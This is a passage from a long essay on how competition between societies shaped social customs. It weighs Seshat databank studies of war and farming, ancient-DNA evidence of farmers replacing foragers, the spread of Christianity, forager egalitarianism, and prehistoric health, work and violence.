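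The American anthropologist Robert Edgerton argued in *Sick Societies* (1992) that every society keeps some beliefs and practices that damage its members' health or happiness, and that a population can survive for a long time in spite of them. Many of his colleagues assumed instead that any long-standing custom of a small society must serve some purpose, even if outsiders couldn't see it. The New Guinea figures make Edgerton's view plausible. If war takes 500 years or more to spread a very useful custom, it will take much longer to remove one that does only moderate harm.

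Smith replies that it is hard to show that such customs reduce the number of surviving children. Howard and Gibson studied female genital cutting in West Africa in 2017. In ethnic groups where most women had been cut, cut women had more surviving children than uncut women, while in groups where cutting was rare, uncut women had more. Where most women are cut, a mother who spares her daughter may therefore harm the girl's chances of marriage. The custom is adaptive for each family as long as its neighbours practise it, but it is painful and dangerous for the girls. Edgerton and Smith can both be right about it, because Edgerton was mostly asking whether customs are good for people and Smith whether they are adaptive.

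A group can also survive despite a harmful custom if it is strong in other ways. Among the Marind-anim of southern New Guinea, several men had intercourse with a bride at her marriage in a ritual meant to make her fertile. The ritual probably spread infections that left many women unable to have children. The Marind-anim were also formidable headhunters, and they kept up their numbers by capturing children from other peoples and raising them as their own. Dutch officials stopped the raids in the early twentieth century, and the population then fell, partly because of new diseases.

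## What made some societies replace others

The Marind-anim kept a ritual that left many of their women childless, but they survived as long as they could capture children from other peoples. If strength in war can make up for a harmful custom, it matters what made societies strong. Scholars have attributed this strength to irrigation, trade, religion, class conflict and war, usually by arguing from a few selected cases. Since about 2010, some have tried to test these explanations against one another with data on hundreds of societies.

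### Seventeen explanations and one databank

Much of this work relies on Seshat, a databank that Turchin and his colleagues set up to record facts about past societies in a standard form, such as how many people they had and whether their armies had professional officers. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, used data on 373 societies in 35 regions, dating from 9600 BC to AD 1900. They drew the regions from ten parts of the world, including in each part at least one region where complex societies appeared early, one where they appeared late and one in between. They followed each region century by century, whichever society held it.

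The researchers measured social complexity in three ways. Scale combines a society's population, its territory and the population of its largest settlement. Hierarchy is the average number of levels in its army, its administration and its settlements. Government counts how many of eleven features a society had, including full-time officials, promotion on merit, written laws, judges and courts. The researchers compared 17 possible causes of complexity.

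| Type of explanation | What the team measured | Did it predict later complexity? |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | Crop yield; how long the region had farmed | Yes |
| Services that large societies need | Public works; irrigation; size of the largest town; markets; money; writing | No |
| Size | Population; territory | No |
| Conflict within the society | Classes; levels of command; grain, which rulers can seize more easily than root crops | No |
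| Religion | Gods who punish wrongdoing; human sacrifice | No |
| War between societies | Variety of weapons and armour; iron and cavalry | Yes, with iron and cavalry strongest |

To help separate causes from effects, the team predicted each society's complexity from conditions a century earlier, allowing for the influence of neighbours and of peoples with related languages. They tested more than 100,000 of the 131,072 possible combinations of seventeen predictors, and scored each model on how closely it fitted the data, with a penalty for every extra predictor. A gap of more than ten points means the worse model has practically no support. The best models that combined farming with services were 23 to 63 points worse than the best models overall, which combined farming with war. A few other predictors appeared in some models, but their effects were weak and some were negative.

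For scale, the best model is

*S*′ = −0.24 + 1.2*S* − 0.04*S*² + 0.10*Y* + 0.00002*F* + 0.16*W*.

Here *S* is a society's present scale and *S*′ its scale a century later, on a measure where 3 corresponds to about a thousand people and 6 to about a million. *Y* is the crop yield in tonnes per hectare, and *F* is the years since farming became common. *W* is 0 for a society with neither iron nor cavalry, 1 for one of them and 2 for both. Growth stops when *S*′ equals *S*. With a yield of one tonne and 4,000 years of farming, that happens at about 48,000 people. Doubling the yield raises the figure to about 156,000. Adding iron and cavalry instead raises it to about 1.2 million. On the model's scale, more than half of the rise to 1.2 million comes in the first three centuries.

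This fits the history of Eurasia fairly well. In each of its main regions, empires of unprecedented size arose three or four centuries after cavalry arrived. The largest empires then stayed at around 3 million square kilometres for nearly two thousand years, until gunpowder arrived. Farming took much longer to have an effect. The first large state usually appeared about two thousand years after a region adopted farming, and 23 per cent of the regions that farmed before 500 BC had produced no large state by 1500.

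Stateless people on the grasslands north of the Black and Caspian Seas were the first to fight on horseback, and the practice spread from there. Because large states did not invent cavalry, it is a good test of cause and effect. *Rise of the war machines*, an analysis of the same databank, likewise traces military technology to world population, links between regions, iron and horse riding, and hardly at all to the size or government of particular states.

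The statistics can't rule out a hidden cause. Trade goods, crops or ideas that spread along the same routes as horses might account for part of their apparent effect. Iron and cavalry spread so closely together that Turchin and colleagues could not separate their effects. They used the variety of weapons as a proxy for the intensity of war because records of deaths and destruction are too patchy, though the two measures agree closely where good records exist. They call their causal conclusions provisional.

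Their result also gives only indirect support to the theory of cultural group selection, which is about norms. Horses are a military technology, and the databank doesn't measure how willing people were to fight for strangers or share with them. The team's inference that war eliminated badly organised societies is plausible, but they observed only that well-armed farming societies grew.

### What the complexity score leaves out

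None of the three measures of complexity covers how long people lived, how much they ate or whether they were free. Overton's scale increased when it took over Netherby's fields, and it would have increased just as much if Overton had enslaved Netherby's people. Some features of government, such as written laws, may protect ordinary people, but Hammurabi's code in Babylon, one of the earliest written codes, prescribed death for anyone who sheltered a runaway slave.

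Turchin's team included public works, such as drinking water, food stores, roads and bridges, among its possible predictors. These were the variables closest to welfare, but they did not help to predict which societies would later become more complex. The team suspects that such services helped large societies last once they had formed. If so, competition favored some things that people wanted, but less than it favored arms and harvests.

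Larger societies do not seem to have treated their enemies better either. Basava (2025), in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, compared 73 societies that ethnographers and historians have described. He found no clear link between indiscriminate killing and population, levels of government or centralisation, and no strong link with formal armies or conquest. Earlier studies disagreed. Keith Otterbein found in 42 societies that centralised ones were more likely to kill women and children, while L. T. Hobhouse and his colleagues found that more advanced farming peoples killed fewer captives.

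Larger societies could plausibly be either more or less cruel in war than small ones. Raiders from a small society attack people in their homes, so they easily kill whoever is there, whereas a professional army may fight far from any village. But a state can exterminate people on a scale that raiders cannot. Small societies also had rules of restraint. The Mae Enga of New Guinea, for example, spared women, children, the wounded and refugees. European states later wrote similar protections into law, but generally did not apply them to the peoples they colonised. A sample of seventy-three societies with uneven records could miss a modest trend towards mercy or cruelty, but probably not a strong one.

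### Disputes about the databank

Seshat's main weakness is missing data. The retracted 2019 paper on moralising gods drew on the databank, and its result reversed direction when critics used only the data that scholars had recorded, according to Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026) in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*. For the 2022 study, Turchin's team filled each gap many times with plausible values, so that the result would reflect uncertainty about the missing data. This is standard practice, but it works less well where whole kinds of society have left few traces.

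Researchers have also questioned whether a single score can describe a society's complexity. Turchin's group had combined nine features of societies into one score that captured 77 per cent of the variation between them. Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, could not fully reproduce the group's method for filling in missing data. With their own method and a corrected version of the data, a single score captured 68 per cent. They also found two broad types of society, and societies of different types sometimes had the same score.

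Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, found that societies on average first grew in size, then developed writing, texts and money, and then grew again. Nearly all Old World regions went through the middle stage, but those in the Americas did not. Iceland and the Valley of Oaxaca in Mexico had similar scores around AD 1000, though few people would call them similar societies. Shin and colleagues suggest that writing and money made further growth possible. The 2022 study found no consistent effect of either, but a model that tests for the same effect at every stage could miss a cause that matters at only one stage.

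The evidence also comes from a fairly small circle of researchers. In November 2026 Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos published a review of cliodynamics, Turchin's name for the mathematical study of history. Of the 127 works they included, 30 per cent engaged with Seshat and 35 per cent had Turchin as an author. Only five had an author working in Latin America, Spain or Portugal. The review does not judge the quality of each study, but it shows that many of the results that agree are not independent. It also cites critics who doubt that a pattern across many societies can establish what caused it.

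### A simulation of three thousand years of war

Before the databank was large enough to use, Turchin's group tested the role of war with a computer simulation. *War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) divided Africa, Europe and Asia into squares 100 kilometres wide. The simulation begins in 1500 BC, when every square with farming is an independent community. Each community can acquire "ultrasocial" traits, which are norms and institutions that hold large societies together but disadvantage the groups within them, such as trust between ethnic groups, professional officials or a religion open to everyone. Communities gain these traits rarely and lose them easily, so the traits would stay scarce without war.

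Communities attack their neighbours, and the side with more squares and more ultrasocial traits is more likely to win. The winner annexes the losing square, which may then adopt the winner's traits and is more likely to do so where military technology is advanced. This technology starts next to the Eurasian steppe, the grassland where horse-riding nomads lived, and gradually spreads outwards. High ground helps defenders and makes defeated communities less likely to adopt the winner's traits.

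The team compared the simulation's results with historical atlases. For each of the three millennia up to AD 1500, they calculated how often each of 2,647 farming squares had belonged to a state of more than about 100,000 square kilometres. The simulation explained 65 per cent of the variation, averaged over 20 runs. Its first large states appeared in Mesopotamia, Egypt and northern China, although the programmers had given those places no head start. Without the spread of military technology, the simulation explained only 16 per cent of the variation. When the technology started in random places, it explained almost none.

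The simulation treats a community that converts to the victor's religion the same as one whose people the victor has killed or expelled and replaced with settlers. It can therefore show where large states would arise, but not how much of their growth came from killing or expelling people.

Russell Thomas, who studied computational social science, objected that the model's labels are more specific than its rules. In a letter to the journal, which he also posted as *Did chariots & cavalry drive social complexity for 3,000 yrs.?* (2013), he argued that an "ultrasocial trait" could be any resource that gives a region power, and that "warfare" could be any kind of expansion, including colonisation or migration. He also pointed out that rulers in the Near East first wanted chariots for prestige, so large states may have come before the military technology. In *If we have mis-communicated, should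 we call the whole thing off?* (2014), he added that countless models could fit the same map, and proposed one in which complexity spreads from the oldest centres along trade routes.

The team replied that ultrasocial traits, unlike ordinary resources, burden a society's parts and so need competition to spread. In *How Do You Eat an Elephant?*, Turchin also said that they had tested alternatives, and he invited Thomas to build his own. Thomas was right that the fit alone cannot identify the cause, though the later comparison of 17 explanations partly provides the test he wanted.

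James Bennett, who also worked on the 2022 study, built a rival model. In Bennett (2022), *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states in the Old World*, all states are equally well run and differ only in how far they can supply an army. A state expands until it meets a strong rival or outruns its supplies. Its warrior class keeps growing after expansion stops, and the warriors compete more fiercely for a share of what the farmers produce until civil war splits the state. Nomad cavalry threatens the nearest states, which improve their armies, and other states then have to keep up. This model explained 73 per cent of the variation. An earlier version without nomads explained 60 per cent, only slightly less than the 2013 simulation.

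Bennett's model has an advantage because its states start where states are known to have existed, but it fits the map without any selection for trust, honest officials or shared religion. The success of the 2013 simulation is therefore weak evidence that such institutions decided which states won. Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020) provide separate statistical evidence that the steppe mattered. In *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe predict the evolution*, they found that a long history of farming and closeness to the steppe both predict where large states arose.

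### Farmers who outnumbered foragers

The simulation starts with farmers already in place. In most of Europe, they had replaced foragers several thousand years earlier. Archaeologists long disagreed about whether foragers had taken up farming or farmers had moved in, because pots and grain would look much the same either way. DNA from ancient skeletons has largely settled the question for Europe. The first farmers of central Europe descended mainly from people in Anatolia, now Turkey, and often got less than a tenth of their ancestry from local foragers. Selina Brace and colleagues found in 2019 that when farming reached Britain around 4000 BC, people of mostly Anatolian descent replaced nearly all of the earlier population.

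Faster population growth alone could have caused most of this replacement. Suppose 100 farmers settle in a region with 1,000 foragers, and neither group kills members of the other. The farmers increase by 1 per cent a year, while the number of foragers stays the same because wild food is limited. After about 230 years the two groups are the same size. After 500 years there are about 14,500 farmers, and if the two groups then merge, only 6 per cent of the combined population's ancestry comes from the foragers.

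The same reasoning predicts how fast farming should spread. If a population grows at a yearly rate *r* and its people scatter at a rate *D*, its frontier advances at about 2√(*rD*) a year. If children settle about 40 kilometres from their parents' home, *D* is about 16 square kilometres a year, and with yearly growth of 2 per cent the frontier moves 1.1 kilometres a year. Albert Ammerman and Luca Cavalli-Sforza applied this formula to early farming in the 1970s, after measuring an average spread of about one kilometre a year from radiocarbon dates.

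DNA shows which groups left descendants but not why they did. Farmers may have pushed foragers off the best land, and Basava notes mass graves at several early farming sites in Europe. Foragers could also change without being replaced, as in the eastern Baltic, where they took up pottery and other innovations without mixing with the Anatolian farmers' descendants.

Farming replaced foraging because it fed more people on the same land, even though early farmers were often less healthy than foragers. Farming populations could also be replaced. Iñigo Olalde and colleagues reported in 2018 that newcomers with ancestry from the steppe replaced about 90 per cent of Britain's gene pool within a few centuries of 2450 BC. Some researchers suspect that disease had weakened the farmers. Frederik Seersholm and colleagues found traces of plague in about one in six of 108 Stone Age people from Scandinavia.

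### Disease and geography in the Americas

Disease had a much clearer part in the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Jared Diamond, a physiologist turned geographer, explained in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) why the germs mostly travelled one way. Thirteen of the 14 large mammal species that people domesticated came from Eurasia. Animals there pulled ploughs and carried loads, and crops spread easily from east to west because places at the same latitude have similar seasons. This led to dense populations, which allowed diseases that need crowds to persist. Diamond traced several of these diseases to livestock. Survivors passed on some resistance. People in the Americas had neither these animals nor these diseases.

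When Francisco Pizarro reached Peru in 1532 with 168 men, an epidemic, probably of smallpox, had already killed the Inca emperor and set off a war between his sons. Pizarro captured the winner. One explanation is that the Spaniards owed their victory largely to the plants and animals of the continent where their ancestors happened to live.

The Seshat research partly supports Diamond's account. Turchin and colleagues note that the Aztecs controlled less than 30,000 square kilometres, partly because people had to carry all their armies' supplies on foot. The Incas, who had llamas, built the only very large empire in the Americas. Horses brought by the Spaniards also helped the Comanche dominate the southern plains. Turchin nevertheless presented the 2013 simulation as evidence against accounts like Diamond's, because it reproduced the map of Old World empires poorly when it included farming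 and geography but not war. But Diamond was mainly comparing continents, and the wild horses that made cavalry possible are the kind of advantage he had in mind.

Diamond's critics object that he leaves too little to human decisions. The geographer James Blaut called the theory environmental determinism and argued that crops crossed latitudes more easily than Diamond allowed, as maize did when it spread north and south from Mexico. The historian Matthew Restall stresses that the Spaniards conquered Mexico with local allies. Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities joined the siege of the Aztec capital in 1521, outnumbering the Spaniards many times over. Many were enemies or resentful subjects of the Aztecs, so the harshness of Aztec rule helped bring down the empire.

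Other critics think germs get too much of the blame. In *Beyond Germs* (2015), Catherine Cameron, Paul Kelton and Alan Swedlund collected studies arguing that war, slavery and hunger made epidemics deadlier and prevented recovery. Arithmetic supports them. A population that loses 30 per cent of its people in an epidemic and then grows by 1 per cent a year recovers in 36 years. Reducing 20 million people to one million would take eight or nine such epidemics with no recovery in between. Smallpox reached Hispaniola only in 1518, after forced labour, hunger and violence had destroyed most of the native population.

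Geography can explain why people from Eurasia were likely to conquer the Americas and not the reverse, but it explains much less about why Spain was the one to do it or why the survivors fared so badly.

### How Christianity spread through the Roman Empire

Christianity replaced the old religions of the Roman Empire without a conquest by outsiders. In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), the sociologist Rodney Stark modelled its growth by assuming that there were 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and that their number rose by 40 per cent every decade, or about 3.4 per cent a year.

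| Year | Christians | Share of 60 million people |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 0.002% |
| 100 | 7,500 | 0.01% |
| 200 | 218,000 | 0.4% |
| 300 | 6.3 million | 10.5% |
| 350 | 33.9 million | 56.5% |

Stark chose a growth rate of 40 per cent a decade to match historians' estimates for the year 300, so his figures are not independent evidence of how many Christians there were. Growth of 30 per cent would have produced only about 900,000 Christians by then, and 50 per cent about 38 million. Stark showed that the growth did not require miracles or mass conversions. A group of 100 had to gain a net four members roughly every fourteen months, and the Mormons grew by an average of 43 per cent a decade in their first century.

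Stark thought that people converted mainly because friends and relatives had. He added that Christians nursed one another through epidemics, which saved lives, and had more surviving children because they rejected abortion and the killing of newborns. But births can explain little of the growth. Even with a generous natural increase of 1 per cent a year, 1,000 Christians would have become only about 13,000 by the year 300. The rest must have been converts. This counts against Hanson's use of Rome as a precedent for the Amish, who grow almost entirely through births.

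The recruits had some reason to think the church would improve their lives. It fed widows and the poor. The emperor Julian, who tried to revive the old religion in the 360s, complained that Christians supported other people's poor as well as their own. Much of the evidence for such charity comes from Christian writers, but Julian had no reason to flatter them.

Conversion became less free once emperors backed Christianity. Constantine adopted the religion around 312 and gave the church money and privileges, and Theodosius banned the old sacrifices in the 390s. Stark estimates there were about 9 million Christians in 312 and 34 million in 350, so nearly three quarters of the growth up to 350 came after imperial support began. The early spread is therefore better evidence that people preferred Christian life than the later spread is.

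### Whether democracies win more wars

Democracy seems a good candidate for a custom that both benefits a society's members and helps it win wars. In *Democracies at War* (2002), Dan Reiter and Allan Stam found that democracies won about three quarters of their wars with other states from 1816 to 1987. Democracies won 93 per cent of the wars they started, while dictatorships won 60 per cent. When attacked, democracies won 63 per cent and dictatorships 34 per cent. Reiter and Stam argued that elected leaders avoid wars they might lose, because defeat would remove them from office, and that soldiers from free societies fight with more initiative.

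A country can win a larger share of its wars by choosing them carefully, without having a stronger army. Suppose two countries have identical armies, but one attacks only when its chance of winning is 90 per cent, while the other will attack at 60 per cent. Their records will differ about as much as those of democracies and dictatorships do, although neither would have an advantage if they fought each other.

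Alexander Downes reanalysed the data in 2009, including wars that ended in a draw and separating states that had been attacked from states that joined a war later. With these changes, democracies no longer had a statistically reliable advantage. Michael Desch had argued earlier that wealth, population and allies explain most of democracies' victories. The Second World War counts as a victory for Britain and the United States, but the Soviet Union inflicted most of Germany's losses.

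Democracies were also rare for most of history, so the wars of the past two centuries, when the richest countries were often democratic, cannot show what competition rewarded before then. The caution that voters encourage benefits a country's people by keeping them out of some wars they would lose. But the Athenian assembly voted for the disastrous invasion of Sicily in 415 BC, and the city surrendered to oligarchic Sparta in 404.

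## What pre-agricultural societies show

Farmers replaced foragers mainly by outnumbering them, which does not show that farmers lived better. Some writers argue that foragers had the better way of life, because they were healthier, freer and more equal than farmers and worked less. Bones and houses give evidence on some of these points. For the rest, scholars rely on anthropologists who lived with foragers in the past two centuries.

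### How foragers stop anyone from taking charge

Levelling means customs by which a group stops any member from dominating the others. The best-known account is *Hierarchy in the Forest* (Boehm, 1999). Boehm, an anthropologist who had also observed wild chimpanzees, asked why chimpanzees and kingdoms have bosses while nomadic foragers do not. He argued that foragers are as inclined to dominate as anyone else but hate being dominated, so the weaker members of a band combine to hold down anyone who tries to rule it.

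These groups mostly use words to keep people from acting like chiefs. The !Kung, foragers of the Kalahari desert in southern Africa, may call a man who acts superior "Big Chief". When a Hadza man in Tanzania tried to get others to work for him, they showed him that they found it funny. The anthropologist Richard Lee was treated similarly in the 1960s, after he bought the !Kung a huge ox for a Christmas feast. For days people told him it was a bag of bones and they would go hungry, but the ox was very fat. One of them explained afterwards that they talk like this to any young man who kills a lot of meat, because otherwise he starts to think of himself as a chief.

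If mockery fails, people ignore the man's orders, stop speaking to him or leave. Geronimo's Apache followers stopped following him when his campaigns had become almost suicidal. If a man has killed several people, the others may be too afraid of him to do any of this, and the band may agree to kill him. It often has one of his own relatives do it, which removes the risk of a revenge killing. The Iliaura of central Australia got rid of a quarrelsome man with a reputation for magic by handing him to a vengeance party from another people.

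Boehm concluded that mobile foragers everywhere probably behave like this, which goes well beyond his evidence. He read scores of accounts of foragers to find a few dozen usable reports, and did not attempt a statistical sample. His reports of executions come from three continents, and the ethnographers heard many of them only as stories. He also found an apparent exception in Greenland, where a powerful shaman had killed repeatedly and was still intimidating his group when the observers left. Boehm supposed that somebody eventually dealt with him.

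In *Fiercely Egalitarian* (2025), Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues more systematically sorted 666 observations from ethnographies of four unrelated African forager peoples. In three of these peoples, members joined forces against anyone who acted like a superior. The fourth, whose members worked for food they would get only later, used fewer levelling customs. But the team chose African peoples because earlier writers had described them as among the most equal. The 400 paragraphs it examined from an initial search of forager records worldwide described hierarchy more often than equality, though the search terms may have favoured that result.

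Levelling also does not extend into the household. Boehm notes that men often gave their wives and children orders they would not have dared to give another man in camp. In *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025) show that supposedly equal societies are often unequal in seven respects, including gender, age and leadership. They think such societies stay fairly equal because most people can defend their own interests, not because people are unusually generous. An experiment with 117 Hadza adults supports this view: when participants privately received more banana chips than an unnamed campmate, only 40.9 per cent gave any away (Eurasia Review, *Egalitarianism Among Hunter-Gatherers*).

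Levelling also does not show that people are egalitarian by nature, and Hanson rejects that inference on Overcoming Bias. Boehm argues that foragers need the custom because they are not naturally egalitarian.

Levelling probably suited most of the men in a band, and many of the women, but it put them at a disadvantage against states. People who desert any leader who gives orders cannot easily keep an army in the field. Foragers sometimes cooperated in the hundreds, in war or in communal hunts, but usually not for long. If states beat such peoples partly because states could command, then competition removed a freedom that the losers valued highly.

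### Shorter farmers

Adults who were hungry or often ill as children tend to be short, and illness can leave pits in the bones or grooves in the teeth. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* (2020) cites a systematic review in which 14 analyses, covering Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas, found that people became shorter with the change to farming. In South Asia, men became about 9 centimetres shorter, according to *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians* (2019), although the skeletons are unevenly spread across regions and periods. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where people came to depend on maize around AD 1150, defects in tooth enamel rose by nearly half, while signs of anaemia rose fourfold and signs of infection threefold.

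*Evolution of Lactase Persistence* (2021) attributes the loss of height to a narrower diet, a greater risk of famine, and the infections that spread in permanent villages. It also notes that people in some places did not become shorter, or even grew slightly taller for a while. *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016) compared 407 adult skeletons from central and south-eastern Europe and found poor growth among early farmers, followed by a gradual recovery over 6,000 years.

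Part of the fall in height in Europe may be genetic, because the farmers who came from Anatolia had different genes for height from the foragers they replaced. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* (2017) estimated height from ancient DNA and found that European foragers were genetically tall and the first farmers much less so. In 2022 Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues tried to separate the effects of genes and health in 167 prehistoric Europeans by comparing each person's bones with the height their DNA predicted. Relative to earlier foragers, farmers of the Neolithic, the first farming period, were about 3.8 centimetres shorter than predicted. When the team also allowed for ancestry in general, the gap fell to 2.8 centimetres and was no longer statistically reliable. Poor health therefore probably explains some of the loss in Europe, but less than the bones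 alone suggest.

Bone lesions are also hard to interpret. A child who dies of an infection within a week leaves a skeleton with no lesions, while one who survives it for months may have time to form them. James Wood and colleagues pointed out in 1992 that a cemetery with more lesions could therefore belong to a healthier population. This weakens the evidence from Dickson Mounds, but it matters less for adult height, since people who grew up short did so whether or not they recovered from illness.

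### Hours of work

In 1966 the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins called foragers "the original affluent society", because he thought they wanted little and could get it quickly. He relied heavily on Lee, who recorded what !Kung adults did over four weeks in 1964 and found that they spent about 15 hours a week getting food. Sahlins also used studies from Arnhem Land in northern Australia, where people spent four or five hours a day on food.

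Critics such as David Kaplan replied that these samples were tiny and that getting food is only part of the work. One of the Arnhem Land groups consisted of nine adults without children. Lee himself later counted 42 hours of work a week among the !Kung: 17 getting food, 6 making and mending tools, and 19 doing housework. Childcare would have added more.

That is still not a long week, since someone with a 40-hour job today also does housework. Farmers are a better comparison, and here Sahlins seems to have been roughly right. Ross Sackett's 1996 survey of time-use studies put the working day at about 6.5 hours among foragers and people who grow crops in simple gardens, and 8.8 hours in societies with intensive farming or industry.

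A 2019 study by Mark Dyble and colleagues recorded the activities of 359 people in ten camps of a single population, the Agta of the Philippines, some of whom have taken up farming. Those who mainly foraged worked about 20 hours a week outside the home, and those who mainly farmed worked about 30. Women in the camps that farmed most had half as much leisure as women in the camps that only foraged. Unlike the first farmers, the Agta deal with traders and landowners, so the figures may not apply exactly to the Neolithic. But they make it likely that many early farmers, especially women, worked longer days than their foraging ancestors.

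### More births and more dead children

Child mortality, the worst feature of forager life, seems to have been about as high among farmers until very recently. Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson calculated in 2013 that, on average, 27 per cent of forager children died in their first year and 49 per cent before adulthood, compared with 27 and 46 per cent in historical populations, which were mostly farmers. Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan, using a smaller set of carefully studied peoples, estimated that 43 per cent of forager children died before the age of fifteen.

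Those historical farmers lived thousands of years after the first farmers, who may have done worse. Abigail Page and colleagues reported in 2016 that Agta mothers who had settled down had more children than mothers who still moved around, and lost more of them, but still had more surviving children. Mothers in a mobile band have to carry small children, and they usually leave three or four years between births. Settled mothers can wean their children onto porridge earlier and become pregnant again sooner.

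Suppose forager mothers have 4.2 children on average, of whom half die, and farming mothers have 6, of whom 60 per cent die. The average forager loses 2.1 children and the average farmer 3.6. But the farmer raises 2.4 children to adulthood and the forager only 2.1, so the farming population grows by a seventh relative to the foragers in each generation, and almost fourfold over ten generations. Farming outcompetes foraging even though the average farming family loses more children.

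Evidence from bones is consistent with this. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) reports that early farmers in the central Mediterranean had smaller bodies while their population grew and births came closer together, possibly because their bodies put less energy into growth and more into fighting disease and having children. Farming was then adaptive in the same way as Overton's rule of early marriage, and in both cases much of the harm fell on women and children.

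### Wealth stayed fairly equal for a long time

Archaeologists often use house size as a stand-in for wealth and summarise the differences with the Gini coefficient. It is 0 when all the houses are the same size, and close to 1 when one household has nearly all the floor space. A village with houses of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 square metres has a Gini coefficient of 0.27.

Kerig, Crema and colleagues (2025), in *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions*, calculated this coefficient for settlements in nine regions of the world. They compared the 2,000 years before and after crops became common, which they defined as domesticated plants making up more than half of plant production. Most regions had a median between 0.2 and 0.3 throughout. The coefficient rose slightly afterward, but the change was too uncertain to count as a real increase. Herding and the use of animals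 to pull ploughs and carts did not produce a reliable rise either.

House size is a rough measure of wealth, since a large house may hold a large family or its animals. It also misses inequality between villages, and a Gini coefficient of 0.27 is possible even when one house is five times the size of another. Even so, large differences in wealth would probably have shown up in house sizes.

Inequality did rise over a longer period. The historian Ian Morris (2022), in *Stop making sense*, draws on several studies which found that it rose after farming began, and fastest once land had become scarcer than labour. It rose more in the Old World than in the Americas, where farmers had no large animals to pull ploughs. In the Near East there is little sign of entrenched inequality before about 5500 BC, some 4,000 years after people there started to domesticate plants. Farming therefore made great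 inequality possible, but inequality did not follow immediately. Many early farmers seem to have become shorter and had less leisure while they were still about as equal as foragers.

### How violent life was without states

In *War Before Civilization* (1996), the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley argued that his colleagues had made the distant past look far too peaceful. He calculated that societies without states lost an average of about 0.5 per cent of their people to war each year, a much higher rate than twentieth-century nations did. But most of his societies grew crops, so the figure is weak evidence about mobile foragers. In 2009, the economist Samuel Bowles studied foragers using data from 15 archaeological sites and eight peoples described by ethnographers. War caused about 14 per cent of adult deaths in his sample.

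By contrast, the anthropologists Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg concluded in 2013 that most killing among mobile foragers is homicide and that war is rare. They took 21 mobile forager peoples from a standard sample of the world's cultures and collected every killing in the early accounts, 148 incidents. In more than half, the killer acted alone. Almost two thirds came from accidents, quarrels between families, executions within the group, or personal motives such as rivalry over a woman. Nearly half of the incidents were among one people, the Tiwi of northern Australia.

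The two sides were partly measuring different things. Fry and Söderberg classified incidents but did not estimate how likely a person was to die in one. Their result could be correct even if foragers faced a high risk of violent death, since killings by personal rivals add to that risk just as raids do. Fry's objection to Bowles's data is more damaging. He pointed out that many of the "war" deaths among South American foragers, such as the Ache of Paraguay, were killings by ranchers and settlers.

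Lee recorded 22 killings over 50 years among about 1,500 !Kung, who had a reputation for gentleness. That is 29 per 100,000 people per year, several times the rate in the United States over the same decades. Bowles's average of eight peoples, in which war causes 14 per cent of adult deaths, implies a far higher rate. If 2 per cent of adults die each year, war kills 280 adults per 100,000. Boehm cites a survey in which most forager peoples feuded or fought with other groups, and well over half of these did so at least once every two years. Foragers varied a great deal, and Bowles's average hides most of that variation.

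Skeletal evidence can understate violence, because an arrow in the stomach may leave no mark on bone. It can also overstate it, because archaeologists are more likely to write about a massacre than about an ordinary cemetery. The clearest early case of violence is Jebel Sahaba, a burial ground in the Nile Valley that is more than 13,000 years old. Isabelle Crevecoeur and colleagues re-examined it in 2021 and found wounds on 41 of 61 people. Some had both healed and fresh wounds, which suggests repeated raids rather than a single battle.

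In *War! What Is It Good For?* (2014), Morris argued that between 10 and 20 per cent of people in Stone Age societies died by violence, compared with 1 or 2 per cent in the twentieth century, world wars included. He thinks war itself caused the decline, because conquerors created larger states whose rulers suppressed fighting among their subjects to protect tax revenue. Lee's record of the !Kung fits this. He found no killings among them after 1955, by which time a headman from the Tswana, a neighbouring farming people, was judging disputes in the area.

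If Morris is right, then so is Turchin's claim that states made ordinary people safer, and the winners were better on a measure that matters to everyone. But recent studies of bones suggest that the most dangerous time may have come after farming began and before states were strong. Linda Fibiger and colleagues reported in 2023 that more than a tenth of early farmers in north-western Europe had injuries from weapons. In the same year, Joerg Baten and colleagues published a study of 3,539 skeletons from the ancient Middle East, which found that violence there peaked between about 4500 and 3300 BC, when towns were growing and states were only forming. It then fell for well over a thousand years under the early states and rose again after about 1500 BC.

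States may therefore have reduced a danger that settled life had made worse, and it is unclear whether their subjects were safer than mobile foragers had been. Morris's measure also leaves out harms that do not kill, so a slave who grew old in a Roman household counts as someone the empire kept safe.

### The foragers whom farmers left alone

Most of what scholars know about forager work, child deaths and levelling comes from peoples who were still foraging when anthropologists arrived. The foragers whom farmers had already replaced may have lived quite differently, so this evidence may not show whether a better way of life lost.

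Singh and Glowacki (2022), in *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene*, explain why recent foragers may be a poor guide to pre-agricultural ones. Farmers took the valleys of the Nile, the Ganges and the Yangtze, where foragers could once have fished all year round. The foragers whom anthropologists know best live in places such as the Kalahari. Two studies found that recent foragers' land was no poorer than farmers' land, but they left out industrial societies, which occupy much of the best land. They also judged land by how much grows on it, which makes a rainforest count as rich even though much of its growth is inedible wood.

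Recent foragers had also long dealt with farmers, traders and governments. By one estimate, the Mbuti of central Africa got 60 per cent of their calories by trading with farmers. The Penan of Borneo, whom outsiders took for survivors of the earliest human way of life, seem to have lived in small mobile groups partly to collect rattan and edible birds' nests for Chinese merchants. Some of the equality that Lee saw among the !Kung may even have been a result of conquest. Their leadership seems to have passed down in families until the 1920s, when Tswana headmen took control of the land and !Kung leaders lost importance.

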